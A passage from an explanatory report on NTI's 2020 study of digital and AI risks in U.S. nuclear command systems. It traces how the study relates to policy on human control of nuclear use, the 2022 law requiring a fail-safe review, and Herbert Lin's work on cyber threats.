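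The hedge argument is stronger for Minuteman III than for Sentinel, because Sentinel depends heavily on software. If all 400 deployed missiles ran the same code, one flaw in it could affect every one of them. But the missiles could still be useful as a backup if the other forces did not share the flaw.

Congress has made it harder to eliminate these missiles. Starting in fiscal year 2017, its annual defense acts required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 of them. The act for fiscal year 2026 made that minimum permanent law and also required the Air Force to keep all 450 launch facilities. Congress would now have to pass a new provision to go lower. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* interprets the change as an effort to protect the missile program while Sentinel's troubles draw criticism. The interviewees who wanted to keep the missiles favored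 the same outcome, but this explanation does not involve their argument about cyber threats.

### What "human control" covers

The government has done more about the role of people in nuclear decisions. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" appears to extend the promise beyond the launch order to warning data and advice.

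In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, one of the report's authors, drafted that commitment while working at the Pentagon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This is the closest connection between the report and the later policy on human control, but it does not show that the report led to the policy.

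A month later, Congress included a similar principle in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the measure to the policy Biden and Xi shared. Under the act, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including how weapons function, checks that orders are genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The full text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning and planning, but it does not define a positive human action or require any test.

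In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode says that key parts of section 1638 came from its work with the House and Senate armed services committees. Encode has an interest in taking credit, but its account is a reason not to assume that the measure came from NTI's report. Encode also calls section 1638 the first U.S. policy on AI in nuclear command and control, although the 2022 review had already made a commitment on human involvement.

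The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but Gillibrand's bill would. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the committee's proposal to concerns involving Anthropic, an AI company, rather than to anything from 2020.

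The current administration's position on human control is less clear. It emphasizes strength in its public case for nuclear modernization. In April 2026 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Air Force cited the new National Defense Strategy, which treats a robust and modern deterrent as paramount, and described work to replace both the weapons and their command systems. Section 1638 remains U.S. policy unless Congress changes it. The Biden–Xi commitment is not a treaty, and it is unclear how much weight the administration gives it.

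The four texts cover different parts of a nuclear decision.

| Text | Status | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Biden administration policy | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Statement of policy in law | Human actions to carry out the president's decision |
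| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Proposal | The decision to launch or detonate |

None of them defines how much human control is enough. In Lin's example, warning and advice are fully automated, but the leader still makes the decision. If other people then carried it out, the arrangement would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording and probably section 1638. The 2022 review seems to require a person at the warning stage too, but it doesn't specify whether that person must examine the data or may simply pass on the alert.

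A workable definition would need to specify who checks the software, what evidence they see, how long they have and whether they can overrule it. The Senate committee's draft covers some of this for autonomous weapons and military AI. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that they have enough data to monitor it, and that the system record how it selected targets. Whether those rules would apply to missile-warning software depends on which systems the final law covers.

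The problem is harder between countries, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other inspect its command systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements should turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't define human control or provide a way to check whether either side maintains it.

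## How was the report received, and did it change the law?

The Council on Foreign Relations makes the strongest claim for the report's influence. Its profile of Dumbacher says the report "led to" a legal requirement for a fail-safe review of U.S. nuclear weapons. The profile gives no year for the law and no evidence for the connection. The requirement is section 1644 of the defense act for fiscal year 2022. The act became law on December 27, 2021, according to the official record, GovInfo's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021). That was 13 months after NTI published the report, long enough for it to have had an effect, but NTI's leaders were campaigning for such a review before the report came out.

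### What Congress asked for

The act required the secretary of defense to set up an independent committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their supporting systems, according to NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*. Section 1623 of an earlier House version, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), was more detailed and covered the weapons, NC3 and the system that warns of and assesses attacks.

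Under the House version, the reviewers would examine the modernization plans and recommend technical, procedural and policy measures. These measures would aim, among other things, to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized or accidental use and "improve the security and reliability of digital technologies". The reviewers would also suggest ways for the United States to reduce nuclear risk, both alone and with its main rivals. The secretary would have one year to send the review to Congress.

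The House drafters justified the review with a precedent. In December 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a five-person committee under Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to assess how well the command system met the always/never requirement. The bill directed the Pentagon to run the new review in a similar way. Its findings add that threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare had emerged since 1990. They don't mention NTI or the 2020 report, but the drafters may still have read it.

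The phrase about digital technologies is the strongest textual evidence of a link, because it closely matches the report's first recommendation. But the words are ordinary, so anyone worried about computers in nuclear forces might have chosen them.

Adam Smith of Washington and Mike Rogers of Alabama introduced the bill in July 2021, but the House Armed Services Committee then replaced its entire text, so their sponsorship doesn't show who wrote section 1623 either.

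The final wording may also differ from the House version. The Senate never passed its own bill, so leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2021). They drew on the House bill, the Senate committee's bill and amendments that senators had filed. The center's list of selected nuclear provisions omits section 1644, so it doesn't show where that section came from.

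### What the timing allows

Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, lead NTI. According to NTI, they had championed a new fail-safe review since early 2020.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Nunn and Moniz begin to press for a fail-safe review |
| Spring and summer 2020 | NTI interviews 17 specialists for its report on digital technology |
| November 2020 | NTI publishes the report |
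| September 2021 | The House committee's bill includes a review |
| November 2021 | Nunn and Moniz publish an article in *The Washington Post* on preventing accidental launches |
| December 2021 | The requirement becomes law |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration says it will commission the review |
| 2024 | The review ends |

The campaign started months before the report was published, so the published report can't have been its origin. Dumbacher and Stoutland worked in the same organization as Nunn and Moniz, who may have known about their early findings. A simpler explanation for the idea is that Nunn had strongly supported Cheney's review, the model for the House bill, when he chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in the early 1990s.

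NTI now says it worked with Congress to secure the mandate for a fail-safe review. It credits its own campaign and doesn't mention the 2020 report, either in that account or in *Failsafe Review*, the October 2022 version of its fact sheet. The report's three recommendations don't include such a review.

Congress was also worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command well before 2020. According to Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2018 required an annual assessment of how well the command system could withstand such attacks.

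The report could still have contributed to the provision. In 2021, NTI was trying to persuade Congress that nuclear safeguards needed a new look, and it probably used its recent finding that 41 of 46 programs had new digital parts. Saying that the report led to the provision is a stronger claim, which needs evidence from the people who wrote it. Useful evidence would include NTI's briefing papers for committee staff, correspondence about the draft, or an account from the lawmaker or aide responsible. Even a drafter who had the report might have written the same section without it, given Nunn's campaign and the 1990 precedent.

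### Advisers and an author in government

Some people involved in the report soon held offices that it addressed. Jill Hruby, one of its two special consultants, became head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2021. Deborah Rosenblum, an NTI executive named in its acknowledgments, became assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs the same year.

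Both appointments gave the report's ideas a possible route into government, but that doesn't show that either official acted on them. Hruby and Rosenblum were experienced specialists who would have known about cyber risks anyway, and they had access to secret assessments far more detailed than a study of public budgets. They also worked in the executive branch, so they could more easily influence how the Pentagon carried out a review than whether Congress required one.

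Dumbacher later worked in the Pentagon's policy office. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, she was the principal force development adviser for nuclear weapons, space and "non-kinetic" capabilities, a category that usually includes cyber operations. She advised senior leaders on budget decisions for major weapons programs and wrote parts of the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets priorities for the military services.

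This was close to the problem she and Stoutland had described, in which managers put cost and schedule ahead of security. If the report's first recommendation influenced the Pentagon through a person, it was most likely Dumbacher. But her advice on particular programs isn't public, and the profile doesn't say that any program changed because of it.

### The new review and its 1992 model

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 27, 2022, ten months after the act became law, the Biden administration promised to commission the review. If the final act kept the House's one-year deadline, the Pentagon had two months left. NTI says that the review concluded in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but it does not name the reviewers or describe their findings.

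The *Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction* on NTI's page is the 1992 report of Kirkpatrick's committee, not the new review.

The public may have to wait a long time for the new report, judging by that older one. More than three decades later, only a redacted version is available, with large parts still classified, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The unclassified parts show that the committee had three working groups and drew on five study groups. To keep the work independent, it heard from authorities outside government, used red teams to challenge its thinking and took account of dissenting views.

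The committee studied two devices that illustrate the always/never conflict. One was an electronic lock that would prevent a crew from using nuclear weapons at sea without the right code. The other could destroy a weapon after launch. It might stop a mistaken strike, but an adversary who learned how to trigger it might also stop an intended one.

The locks are the clearest result. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and a 1995 statement to Congress mention plans to add coded control devices to ballistic missile submarines, and the work apparently finished in 1996 or 1997. Much less is public about what happened to the idea of destroying weapons in flight. The effects of the 2024 review could likewise appear in later budgets or policy documents while its findings stay secret.

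The 2020 report may have influenced the law on fail-safe reviews, the law may have influenced the report, or the ideas they share may simply have been common sense. NTI says it is unclear which of these three explanations applies to a similar overlap involving the 1992 committee. At least four of that committee's proposals for reducing risk also appeared in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, when the committee was still at work.

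### A similar argument from Herbert Lin

Most of the readily available discussion of the 2020 report comes from NTI and Dumbacher, so it doesn't show whether officials, journalists and other researchers approved of the report or ignored it.

Lin's essay, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2021, seven months after the report, discusses many of the same issues. Lin adapted it from a forthcoming book, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, and none of the essay's 38 endnotes cites NTI's report. Lin seems to have reached similar conclusions independently.

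The agreement is still not fully independent, because both works rely partly on the Government Accountability Office's 2018 audit of weapons cybersecurity and on General Hyten's remark that nuclear command would be intertwined with the Pentagon's new joint network. If either source was misleading, it could have misled all three authors.

Lin explains more fully why new systems tend to be less secure. Users ask for more functions, which usually make the software more complex. Complex software has more places where flaws can go unnoticed and is harder to check. Users rarely give up a function for security, so the people who oversee the programs have to make them choose.

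Lin's remedy is to define the few things a nuclear command system must do, build a simple system that does them, and add other functions only afterward. For example, bomber crews might not need to receive new targets in flight or report the damage they have seen. Some complexity is worth keeping, such as the sensors that prevent a weapon from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of a real delivery.

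Lin would also run the old and new command systems side by side for a long period and compare their outputs. This would be expensive and awkward, but a new system would lack the decades of fixes made to the old one. He would give Strategic Command its own money for its nuclear needs, because the services that control the budgets care mostly about conventional war. Dumbacher and Stoutland relied more on thresholds and reviews at each stage of procurement.

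The essay also shows a limit of NTI's count, though Lin doesn't discuss it. Senior military leaders considered the cyber threat to the existing command system "fairly minimal". Lin attributes the low threat to the fixed point-to-point wires connecting the system's parts, not to the parts' age. Even newly modernized parts had added little risk while they were part of that older structure. If Lin is right, the number of programs with new digital parts matters less than the number that will join a wider network, which NTI did not count.

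Lin didn't expect warnings like these to have much effect. He describes the history of the field as one of "cyber security reports being issued and ignored", and says that even officials who accept that security is important rarely give up other features for it.

### How the argument changed after 2020

*U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (Dumbacher, 2021) brought the report's findings to a wider audience. The essay appeared on War on the Rocks, a website about defense and foreign policy, in March 2021, two months into the Biden administration. It repeated the report's three recommendations and added the recent example of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached U.S. government networks through a supplier's software.

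The essay also made the report's main number sound stronger. The report had found new digital components in 89% of programs, which the essay changed to "almost 90 percent of weapons systems". NTI's sample of programs also included command and warning equipment, so the new wording could lead readers to apply the figure to the weapons themselves.

Similarly, Dumbacher wrote of machine learning's "growing role" in the nuclear mission, citing the report's combined figure for automation and machine learning, nearly a quarter of programs. The essay uses the correct unit here, programs, which suggests that the earlier phrase was loose wording and not a new finding.

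Dumbacher's view of the risks also shifted slightly. In the report, she and Stoutland placed cyber defense and early warning toward the riskier end of their chart. In the essay, early warning is still her main concern, but she groups cyber defense with backup power and planning software as "more straightforward" uses of automation. She still warns that all of them bring security risks. She doesn't explain the change and may just have been simplifying for a shorter article.

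Dumbacher's essay does not propose a fail-safe review or present the report as part of the case for one, even though Nunn and Moniz had been promoting such a review for about a year and she still worked for NTI.

NTI has since made digital risks central to its case for these reviews. In its 2022 fact sheet, NTI cited cyber technology as a reason to hold one, and it now cites AI as well. Since 2023, it has also held workshops to build support and know-how for such reviews among officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A government can review its own arsenal without negotiating a treaty or showing its systems to a rival, which makes the proposal easier to accept than most forms of arms control. NTI does not report that any of the five countries has completed a review.
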